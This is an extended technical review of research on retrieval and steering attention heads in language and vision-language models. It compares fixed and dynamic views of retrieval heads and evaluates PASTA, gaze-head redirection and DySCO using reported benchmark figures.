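The view makes three claims about any given model: a small share of its heads does the retrieving, those heads stay largely the same under further training, and the model needs them as a group, though not necessarily each one. When Bayram disabled the slow-turning entries in OLMo-2 one head at a time, accuracy did not change. Wu and colleagues also call retrieval heads universal, meaning that every long-context model they tested has some. The particular heads differ between models, so a list made for Llama is of no use for Mistral.

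The set is "fixed" in that the same heads are able to retrieve across prompts, though some may be inactive on a given prompt. In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads copied at least one token of the needle in every context that Wu and colleagues tried, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. The other retrieval heads became active only for certain tokens or contexts. The rival view, that retrieval shifts among a wider set of heads, starts from this variation.

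## The case that retrieval is spread over a changing set of heads

A head is listed as a retrieval head if it copies often enough over hundreds of trials, so the list doesn't show which heads are copying when the model writes a particular word. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that this averaging hides most of what happens. They claim that a model uses a different set of heads for nearly every token, that many heads outside any short list take part, and that the heads that do best on average can't substitute for the ones active at a given moment. If they are right, anyone who reads or steers a short fixed list will often include heads that aren't retrieving at that moment and miss others that are.

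### Scoring one token at a time

Lin and colleagues keep the copying test of Wu and colleagues but drop the averaging. At each step $t$, let $i^*$ be the prompt token on which head $h$ puts its largest weight, and let $\hat{y}_t$ be the token the model writes. Then

$$S_t(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i^* \text{ lies in the needle and } x_{i^*} = \hat{y}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

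The head that copied seven of the ten tokens in "This agreement ends on 3 May 2027 at noon." would score 1 at seven steps and 0 at three. It is a retrieval head while the model writes "agreement" but not while the model writes "at". Averaging $S_t(h)$ over the needle's tokens gives roughly the old retrieval score, so the two views start from the same kind of measurement and differ in whether they describe its average or the variation around that average.

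The needle in these tests is the words "The magic word is" followed by a long random code, which no model could have seen in training.

### How much the active set changes

In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once, but an average of only about 13 did so at each step. That number varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.7.

Lin and colleagues compare the active heads with a fixed list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the fixed list is A, B, C and D, and the active heads are C, D and E. Two heads are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. The index also depends on the sizes of the sets. If only C and D are active, it is 2/4, or 0.5, even though every active head is on the list.

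| Model | Heads | Active at an average step | Active at least once | Jaccard index, top 20 | Jaccard index, top 100 | Share of active heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.12 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.10 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.18 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.06 | at least 99% |
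| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.06 | at least 99% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, an index of 0.35 with the top 20 means that eight or nine of the 13 active heads are on the list. Anyone who relies on it will miss four or five active heads and include 11 or 12 idle ones.

Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from longer lists. The index falls as the list grows, reaching 0.12 with the top 100 heads, and they take this as proof that the active heads are not just rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool. Their own figures suggest the opposite. With an average of 12.97 active heads per step and a list of 100, the average index can't exceed 0.1297, because the two sets together contain at least 100 heads. The reported average is 0.1236, which requires an average of at least 12.36 shared heads per step. The last column of the table applies this arithmetic to all five models, assuming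 that both averages cover the same steps.

A fixed tenth of Llama-3.1-8B's heads does nearly all the copying at any moment. At least 138 of the 238 heads that ever copied are outside that tenth, but together they account for at most 5% of the copying activity.

The active set does change quickly within the pool. The Jaccard index between the sets for consecutive tokens averages 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 in Phi-4-mini. For two sets of 13 heads, 0.28 means that five or six heads appear in both. Some of this turnover probably comes from the all-or-nothing score. A head with a weight of 0.31 on the right token and 0.30 on another scores 1, and a tiny shift between the two weights drops the score to 0, although the head's output barely changes.

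### Masking the heads that are active now

Lin and colleagues generated every token twice to test whether the set of heads copying at a given step matters. They ran the model normally, noted which heads were copying, discarded the token, masked those heads and ran the step again. For comparison, they masked either fixed heads from the top of the list or random heads, matching the average number masked in the dynamic condition.

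Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every context length and needle position, whereas masking the fixed or random heads made it fail at only some of them. One wrong character in the code counts as a complete failure, so a model that got each token of a 20-token code right 90% of the time would reproduce the whole code in only 12% of trials.

This comparison favours the dynamic set by construction. Lin and colleagues choose its members after a normal run has shown which heads are pointing at the correct token, and then they mask all of them. The fixed set includes heads that are inactive at that step, so masking them has little effect, and it leaves other active heads in place. Masking the dynamic set would therefore do more damage even if a permanent pool of 100 heads did all the retrieving, with different heads active at different steps. Bayram also found that masking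 a long enough fixed list can make retrieval fail in OLMo-2. A fairer control would mask, at each step, heads that were active at some other step of the same answer. If that did little harm, the timing would matter, as Lin and colleagues claim.

A second experiment gradually masked the active heads in a text of 5,000 tokens. Once five or more were masked, heads from the fixed top 20 that had not been copying began to do so. Their number peaked within each answer at between 4.5 and 7, averaged over trials. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the fixed heads can't replace the dynamic ones. But fewer than 20 heads are active at a typical step, so by then the masking usually removed every head that had been copying. The result shows that the substitutes could not sustain retrieval alone, but not that each active head is irreplaceable.

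The argument is less circular on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. A head's score is the share of its attention on the supporting facts, excluding the first tokens of the prompt and the most recent ones. The score doesn't use the token being written. Masking the heads that scored highest at each step again hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than masking the same number of fixed heads. But the comparison still favors step-by-step selection to some extent, because it picks whichever heads are attending to the right facts at that moment.

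### Predicting which heads are active

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal state can be used to predict which heads will retrieve. They compared the last layer's output at one step with the heads' scores at the same step and at later ones, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of numbers from each set that gives the strongest correlation between the two. That correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. A small neural network trained on the same-step data identified which heads were active with an F1 between 0.80 and 0.86 across the five models.

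They interpret this as an "internal planning mechanism". The same-step results can't support that, because the last layer's output exists only after all the heads have run. That output also determines the next token, which the score depends on. The correlations with later steps are more interesting, but there may be a simpler explanation for them, which is that the state records how far the model has got in a very predictable answer and different heads tend to copy different parts of it.

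The practical test used a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant text for the model while it writes. The model first drafted an answer to a HotpotQA question with the passages hidden. When a detector flagged the draft as unreliable, the system chose five heads and averaged their attention over the passages. It then showed the model only the text around the positions that received the most attention and had it rewrite the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

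| Model | Five heads predicted at each step | Five fixed retrieval heads | Five fixed random heads | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 | 42.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B shows a clear gain, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads score higher than the predicted ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this smaller model has so few heads that each must serve several functions. In Llama-2-13B, even random heads do nearly as well as chosen ones. The gain in Llama-3.1-8B also depends on using exactly five heads. With ten, the predicted heads scored 28.6%, the fixed heads 28.0% and a fixed random set 27.6%. Choosing heads again at each step can help, but this test gives little reason to expect it to help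 in general.

### Where in an answer the heads change

Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, looked for the moments when the active heads change. They wanted to save memory by storing more of the prompt for the heads that need it, which would be difficult if the set of active heads kept changing. They measured a head's activity as the largest weight it puts on any single prompt token, again leaving out the first and most recent tokens. They summed this over the whole answer, ranked the heads by the total, and checked how well activity at one moment predicted the ranking.

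Activity at the last token of the prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the final ranking. At the first token of the answer, the correlation was 0.77. For code, it was only 0.41 at the first answer token, because about five tokens of formatting, such as the keyword "def", come before anything specific to the problem. At the first token with real content, the correlation for code was also 0.77.

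Much of the shift happens when the model goes from processing the prompt to generating text, and some happens at formatting tokens. The ranking of heads is fairly stable from one content token to the next. This doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues, who counted exact copying rather than measuring attention strength, but it suggests that turnover looks smaller on a graded scale.

Choosing heads separately for each prompt also helped. Go and Park limited Llama-3.1-8B to 10% of its key-value cache on RULER, a long-context benchmark. Accuracy was 89.9% when they divided that memory among heads by their activity at the first content token, and 80.6% with HeadKV, which ranks heads once in advance. With the full cache, it was 93.9%. The two methods also differ in which tokens they keep, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole gap. A fixed ranking sometimes scored higher. On code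 generation with Mistral-7B, HeadKV scored 35.4% and Go and Park's method 31.1%.

### Do different tasks use different heads?

If heads changed freely with the task, removing the ones that matter for one task should not affect accuracy on the other tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight fact-extraction tasks built from 10-K filings, the annual reports companies submit to the US securities regulator. For each task and model, they ranked heads with a detector that takes the question into account, removed the top heads, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

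The damage spread broadly across tasks within each model, which fits a shared pool of heads better than a separate mechanism for each task. Activation patching also supported these heads' role in answering. Restoring their original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability the correct answer had lost, while restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads in the same layers did not.

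Anand and colleagues found that the head groups that do the most damage when removed mostly come from different tasks in different models. After allowing for the number of heads removed, one model's results accounted for only 2% to 15% of the variation in another's. The tasks that collapse were more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. A task's fragility therefore seems to depend partly on the task itself, perhaps on how much exact lookup it requires, whichever heads a model uses for it.

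Other evidence suggests a pool of partly specialised heads. Zhao and colleagues found that, within one citation task, different heads attended to a source document's number and to the claim inside it. In models that also process images and sound, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that a string of digits engages largely the same heads whether the input is audio or visual, while a different kind of target engages a partly different set. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) compared the heads that Qwen3-VL uses to transcribe text in images with those that copy in an ordinary needle test. Of the top 20 heads, 13 to 15 were the same, depending on the transcription task.

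### Counting records in a long text

Most needle tests ask for one fact, so they can't show whether a model uses its heads differently when it needs several. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 sentences, each giving a city's audit score, in a long text and asked models how many there were. They compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers over 12 model groups was 100% for three sentences, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. Over texts of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning before answering raised average accuracy in every group, by 28 to 63 percentage points.

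A model that answers immediately has to take in all the records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. They score a head for it by

$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N}, \qquad H_h = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{hj} \ln p_{hj}$$

where $M_h$ is the total attention the head gives to the $N$ records as the model answers, and $p_{hj}$ is record $j$'s share of that total. The term $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. If a head gives four records 0.6 of its attention in equal parts, it scores 0.6. If all of that goes to one record, it scores 0.15.

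A model that reasons before answering lists the records one by one, and some heads attend to whichever record comes next. A head's targeted-retrieval score is the attention it gives to the next record just before the model writes it. When the third, fourth and fifth records were next, one head in Qwen3-8B gave them 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention it gave to all records.

In this behaviour, the place a head reads from can change at every step while the same head does the reading. Discussions of "dynamic" retrieval can confuse this with a change in which head does the reading.

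Shan and colleagues used one group of prompts to choose a fixed set of heads for each kind of retrieval, then masked those heads on other prompts. Masking 32 broad heads in Qwen3-8B changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. Masking six in Gemma-4-E4B changed its count by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. Masking the targeted heads while the models were listing records raised the rate at which they missed the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. These are large effects for sets chosen in advance, although the targeted test used only ten cases per model.

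Qwen and Gemma differed greatly in how many heads had to be masked before retrieval failed. Qwen still found the next record in at least nine of ten cases with 64 targeted heads masked, and its success fell to four in ten only when 128 of its 1,152 heads were masked. Masking small groups made some later heads attend more to the next record, which may be one reason Qwen kept finding it. In Gemma, masking a single head reduced success to one in ten. Only 56 of Gemma's heads can attend to the whole text, so it has fewer possible substitutes.

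That Gemma head, the fifth in layer 30, is also among the six chosen for broad retrieval. The two scores therefore describe two ways of retrieving, and one head can do both. Training seems to influence which way develops. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on a similar task. The one trained only on final counts developed broad heads in its first layer, while the one also trained on lists of the items developed targeted heads in its last layer.

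### How far the two views conflict

A changing set of active heads is consistent with the older view. Wu and colleagues did not claim that all retrieval heads are active all the time, and some of the heads they found copied only part of a needle, such as the words about eating a sandwich.

The remaining dispute is over how long a fixed list has to be and what it misses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 20 heads covers about two-thirds of the copying at an average step. By the same arithmetic as before, 50 heads cover at least 81% and 100 cover at least 95%, but about 88 of the 100 are idle at any given moment. Lin and colleagues have shown that short lists miss a good deal, but not that retrieval extends beyond a fixed pool of heads. Their evidence that other heads can't replace those active at a given moment comes mainly from the comparison that favours this claim.

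The per-token score also has a practical limit, because it identifies the active heads only after the model has chosen its token. Anyone who wants to change that token has to decide which heads to adjust beforehand. Running each step twice would solve this, but it would take about twice the compute needed for generation. Otherwise, the heads have to be predicted or taken from a list drawn up in advance.

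## The case for redirecting a few chosen heads

Most people who steer attention choose the heads in advance. They argue that heads have different functions. If only some heads carry information from a passage into the answer, then forcing those heads to attend to the passage should make the model use it. Forcing the others would only disrupt their other functions.

### PASTA

The approach began with PASTA, short for Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. It lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis, much as a writer uses bold type. With $G$ for the set of marked tokens, each steered head swaps its attention weights for new ones:

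$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in G \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in G} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} A_{ij}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0.01 in their experiments, and $C_i$ makes the weights sum to 1 again.

Suppose a head gives a marked instruction 10% of its attention. The method cuts the other 90% to 0.9%, so the total is 10.9% and the instruction's share rises to 10/10.9, or about 92%. An instruction that started with 1% would end up with about 50%, and one that started with 0.1% would get only 9%. The method therefore has the most effect on heads that were already giving the marked text some attention. Zhang and colleagues preferred to multiply the weights rather than add a fixed amount to each because multiplying keeps the marked tokens in the same proportions relative to one another.

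To choose the heads, they steered each head on its own, measured how well the model then did on 1,000 training examples of a task, and ranked the heads by the result. They repeated this for each task and kept the heads that appeared near the top of every ranking. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, they took the top 300, 400 or 500 from each ranking, and the lists had 25, 53 or 86 heads in common, respectively.

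They tested four tasks, all built from short texts:

- In JSON formatting, the model reads a biography and must give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The marked text is the instruction.
- In pronoun changing, it must rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "she" and "he". The marked text is again the instruction.
- In BiasBios, it must name a person's occupation, and the marked text is the first sentence of the biography, which states it.
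- In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the marked text is the new one.

The table compares PASTA with the plain prompt and few-shot prompting, which puts three solved examples in the prompt. "Unseen task" means the task being tested was not used to choose the heads.

| | LLaMA-7B, average | LLaMA-7B, valid JSON | LLaMA-7B, correct JSON content | GPT-J, average | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, correct JSON content |
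|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 | 60.0 | 54.9 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| Few-shot prompt | 73.5 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.7 | 84.2 | 72.7 |
| PASTA, unseen task | 85.9 | 88.2 | 49.1 | 77.8 | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| PASTA, tested task used for selection | 95.5 | 96.6 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 91.5 | 18.6 |

The paper's main result is a 22-point gain over few-shot prompting for LLaMA-7B, from 73.5 to 95.5. This gain requires labelled examples of the task the user cares about. On unseen tasks the average gain is about 12 points, and on one of them, JSON formatting, the steered model gave the right occupation less often than the model with a plain prompt.

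### Compliance against quality

The problem was starker in GPT-J. When the tasks used to select heads included the tested one, valid JSON rose from 29% to 92%, but correct content from the biography fell from 25% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of steered heads in LLaMA-7B. Steering more heads made the model follow the marked text more closely, but past a certain point the content and fluency of its answers got worse. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

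Steering every head in LLaMA-7B did worse on JSON formatting than steering none. By the arithmetic above, a head that gave the instruction 10% of its attention has only 8% left for everything else once it is steered. If that happens in every head, the model has little attention left for the biography, which may explain the result.

The rule for choosing heads was loose. A head in LLaMA-7B only had to rank in the top 400 of 1,024 on each of four tasks. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 heads would pass by chance. In fact 53 did, so there is some agreement between tasks. For JSON formatting in GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Zhang and colleagues took the top 350 from each ranking. Unrelated rankings would have about 167 heads in common, and these had 153. That is about a third of the model's heads and shows no sign of agreement between tasks.

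Steering those 153 heads produced the drop in correct content. When Zhang and colleagues instead steered the heads that ranked highest on JSON formatting alone, GPT-J produced valid JSON 86% of the time and correct content 79% of the time. The drop also disappeared with a reworded prompt, where steering raised correct content from 50% to 68%. The loss therefore depends on which heads are steered, how many there are, and how the prompt is phrased.

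Redirecting heads can also reduce fluency, which Zhang and colleagues measured by how varied a text's word sequences are. They discarded any result that scored below 3.0. On pronoun changing as an unseen task, GPT-J complied 92% of the time, but its fluency fell from 5.91 to 3.00, the lowest score they allowed.

Heads chosen on LLaMA-7B also worked on Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, which fits the view that a model's important heads stay important after further training. Steering the JSON-specific heads raised Vicuna's rate of valid JSON from 65% to 91%, although steering the heads common to all four tasks left it at 66%. Without steering, Vicuna changed pronouns correctly 96% of the time, compared with 72% for LLaMA-7B. Ordinary instruction training had already fixed much of what PASTA was fixing, so PASTA's scores are now mostly of historical interest.

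### Later tests of PASTA

Other groups got much smaller gains. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, applied PASTA to reading comprehension with four models, three datasets and two prompt orders. They also searched more widely for the best number of heads. Average accuracy was 43.2% with no emphasis, 49.4% with PASTA, and 48.7% with an "emphasize" tag typed around the text. PASTA was the best method in only six of the 24 combinations, and it lowered accuracy in some. When the passage came before the question and PASTA emphasised the passage, GPT-J's accuracy on a set of deliberately hard questions fell from 46.2% to 41.7%. With no emphasis, putting the passage before the question instead of after it raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%.

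*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) used PASTA as a baseline and reports that, at the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.01, it lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The comparison put PASTA at a disadvantage because the paper selected PASTA's 50 heads using ten examples instead of a thousand.

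PASTA also takes a lot of computation to set up and extra time and memory to run. Profiling four tasks with 1,000 examples each takes about four million runs of LLaMA-7B, one for every combination of head and example. Zhang and colleagues found that 200 examples per task gave nearly the same result on JSON formatting, but that still requires hundreds of thousands of runs. During use, the software has to build the full table of attention weights to change it, whereas fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save time and memory by never building that table. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that PASTA added 1.03 seconds per sample and nearly doubled memory use.

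Several recent methods keep the idea of a chosen subset but find it by inspecting the model instead of by trial and error:

- *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) ranks heads by how much attention they give to the relevant parts of a program when the model writes its first token, and steers about the top quarter in each steered layer.
- Li and colleagues ask each model a relevant and an irrelevant question about the same text, and choose the heads whose keys for that text change most between the two.
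- Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, deal with prompts in which a user's instruction contradicts the system's. They use direct logit attribution to find the heads through which the user's instruction contributes more to the first token of the answer than the system's does.

These rules differ on what makes a head a good target. The first picks heads that already attend to the right place and strengthens them, while Zeng and colleagues pick heads in which the wrong text dominates and correct them. The two rules could easily choose different heads on the same prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares PASTA with other methods that steer every head.

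### Gaze heads

The strongest evidence for steering a few heads comes from vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the words of the prompt. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to whichever part of an image the model is currently describing. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They used strips of six comic panels because it is easy to check which panel a description matches.

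The researchers first tried to control the model without changing individual heads. Asking the model to read a strip in reverse changes the residual stream in a consistent way, and adding that change during a normal run, at any one of layers 20 to 28, made the model count panels from the right. But when they built a similar vector for each of the 720 possible panel orders, only the one for reverse order worked well. The model can follow any order when a prompt states it, so something else had to be directing it to particular panels.

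To find the heads responsible, they asked the same question about each panel in turn ("What is happening in the k-th panel from the left?") and recorded where every head attended from the last token of the prompt. Let $A_{k,j}$ be the total attention a head gives to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. Then

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

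A head that gives half its attention to whichever panel the question names scores 0.5. A head that always gives 0.6 of its attention to the first panel scores only 0.1, because the question names that panel one time in six. A head that follows the question perfectly but gives images only 1% of its attention scores 0.01. Most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.05 or less, and a few scored above 0.5. The top 100, the gaze heads, are mostly in layers 20 to 28.

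These heads also attend to the panel being described when nobody asks about a particular one. As the model described a strip from beginning to end, their attention stayed on the first panel during the first description, moved to the second within a few tokens of the text doing so, and kept following the text through the sixth. When the model described the strip backwards, their attention moved through the panels in reverse order. A hundred other heads did not show this pattern.

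### Redirecting them

To test whether the gaze heads control the text or only follow it, Gandikota and Bau asked the model what the main event in a strip was and forced the heads to attend to one panel while it answered. They added a large constant $\delta$ to the scores of that panel's tokens before the softmax and subtracted it from the scores of the other panels' tokens. They did this for every panel of 500 new strips, 3,000 cases in all, and had another model, Claude Sonnet, pick the panel that best matched each answer. Meaningless answers counted as failures.

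The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When the question asked about "this panel" without saying which one, the rate was 79.4%. Forcing 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Forcing all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the output became unusable.

Both controls need careful interpretation. The random heads came from the later part of the network. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, the success rate was 38.6%, still less than half that of the gaze heads but well above chance. In the all-heads control, $\delta$ was effectively infinite. Gandikota and Bau did not change the scores of text tokens, but a head's weights must sum to 1, so a bias that large also takes practically all of the head's attention away from the text. With every head forced, none could attend to the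 question or the words the model had already written. The collapse shows that most heads must stay free to do other things, but it doesn't show that a mild bias on all of them would fail.

Redirecting the heads also works in the middle of an answer. Gandikota and Bau moved the gaze heads to a new panel every 50 tokens, in a scrambled order, and the order of the model's descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the imposed order. When the judge labelled all six segments without knowing the schedule, it found the intended panel in 71% of them, against 16% with random heads. The model still numbered its descriptions "1, 2, 3" as if it were moving from left to right. Evidently the gaze heads supply the content of the descriptions, while the numbering comes from other parts of the network.

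### Which heads, how many and how hard

How the heads are chosen matters a great deal. Gandikota and Bau ran the same intervention on heads chosen by two older rules. One rule picks Image Heads, which give images an unusually large amount of attention for their layer, and the other picks Localization Heads, whose attention falls on a compact area. Researchers had designed the first rule to reduce hallucination and the second to locate objects, so neither was meant for steering.

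| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image Heads | Localization Heads | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 150 | 75.6% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The older rules rate a head by how much or how narrowly it attends to the image at one moment. The gaze score measures whether the head's attention moves when the question changes, and it is a much better guide to which heads can redirect the model, particularly for short lists. The top ten gaze heads include one of the top ten Localization Heads and none of the top ten Image Heads. Only 13 heads are in the top hundred under all three rules. But two lists that share less than half their heads with the gaze list still redirect the model 60% to 69% of the time, so the gaze heads can't be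 the only ones that work.

Accuracy rises with the number of heads up to 100 and then falls, as it did with PASTA. As the strength of the push, $\delta$, increases, accuracy rises and then roughly levels off. With $\delta = 1$, which makes the chosen panel about seven times as heavy relative to the others, accuracy was 33.2%. With $\delta = 10$ it was 79.8%, and it stayed between 76.8% and 83.1% for values up to 10,000. Settings from 10 upwards should all give the chosen panel nearly all the weight, so the six-point spread among them is a reason not to read much into small differences, including the exact peak at 100 heads. Accuracy varied more with the wording of the question, from 64.7% to 83.1% over five versions, and was highest with the default wording.

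Heads found on comics also work on photographs. Gandikota and Bau steered them to the outlined area of a single object in images from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and asked the model to name the main object there. It named the right object 76.5% of the time, against 25.9% with random heads. Accuracy was lower for small objects, at 61.7%, even though the test left out most of them for covering too few image tokens.

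### Models without gaze heads

The same procedure gave very different results in different models. The table shows the number of heads that worked best in each model and the accuracy with that number. Gandikota and Bau chose the best number using the same strips on which they report accuracy, which slightly inflates the best accuracies.

| Model | Vision encoder | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Random other heads |
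|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | trained | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | trained | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | trained | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | trained | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | trained | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
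| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The best number of heads to redirect was ten of 448 in the smallest model and 500 of 4,096, or 12%, in the largest, which is more than "a few heads" suggests. A control score near zero means the intervention ruined the model's output. This happened in Qwen2-VL, so redirecting even 90 badly chosen heads can break a model.

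The second column gives Gandikota and Bau's tentative explanation for the failures. In the models that redirect well, developers trained the vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens, together with the language model. In the LLaVA models and Bunny they kept it frozen, and its tokens may describe the image as a whole, too vaguely for any head to pick out one panel. Bunny and Ovis use the same encoder, frozen in Bunny and trained in Ovis, and score 8.3% and 68.7%. The gap is suggestive, but the two also have different language models and training data. Nobody has yet compared frozen and trained versions of the same encoder with everything else held equal.

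### DySCO

PASTA needs a user to mark the important text, and Gandikota and Bau chose the panel themselves. In a long document, finding the important text is usually the hard part. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use retrieval heads to find it. Their method, DySCO, reads a few heads at every step to see which tokens matter, then boosts those tokens in all heads.

The idea came from a test called Path Traversal, in which the model gets a long list of one-way connections between cities and has to trace a four-step route. Each step requires finding one line in the list. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its retrieval heads still ranked the right line among the top 5% at most steps, but the line received less attention, too little for the rest of the model to use it.

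DySCO writes each token in three stages:

1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers, where the retrieval heads are, and averages those heads' attention. With $R$ for the set of retrieval heads, the relevance of token $j$ at step $t$ is

$$r_{t,j} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{h \in R} A^{(h)}_{tj}$$

   It then smooths this over time, giving 60% weight to the current step and 40% to the running average from earlier ones.

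2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the relevance, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

3. It runs the whole model, adding $\ln \beta$ to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by $\beta$.

The first stage partly solves a problem with Lin and colleagues' score, which can identify the copying heads only after the model has chosen its token. DySCO calculates relevance from attention alone, so it can do this before the model chooses the token. Because this stage stops at the middle layers, it takes about 60% of the computation of a normal step. The list of heads is fixed, but the tokens they select can change at each step. For Qwen3-8B, Ye and colleagues took 16 heads from a published list of heads that attend from a question to the passage answering it.

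Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with ordinary generation and with uniform sharpening, which makes every head put even more of its attention on the tokens it already weights most heavily. The figures are accuracy on Path Traversal.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, uniform sharpening | 59 | 46 | 25 | 2 |
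| Qwen3-8B, DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B, uniform sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B, DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

DySCO helps most when the model's performance has dropped but not collapsed. It could not restore Qwen3-8B's performance at 32,000 tokens.

The gains were modest on more realistic material. With 128,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-8B improved from 16.1 to 19.6 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one conversation among many similar ones, and from 28.6 to 34.7 on LongBench v2, which requires several steps of reasoning over real documents. LongBench v2 is the fairer test because Ye and colleagues tuned DySCO's settings on MRCR. But they used only 264 LongBench questions across all lengths, so the six-point gain represents at most about 16 questions. When models answered directly, without written reasoning, the average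 over several recall tasks rose from 40.3 to 42.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and only from 50.8 to 51.0 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's direct answers on LongBench v2 got slightly worse.

Two further experiments with Qwen3-8B tested whether it matters which heads are read and whether the boosted tokens are updated at each step. On Path Traversal at 16,000 tokens, ordinary generation scored 19% and DySCO scored 33%. Reading 16 random heads gave 20%, and boosting a set of tokens fixed at the start gave 23%, so nearly all of the gain came from reading the right heads at each step. On LongBench v2 with up to 64,000 tokens, DySCO raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, but random heads reached 47.0 and fixed tokens 47.5, so about half the gain did not depend on retrieval heads.

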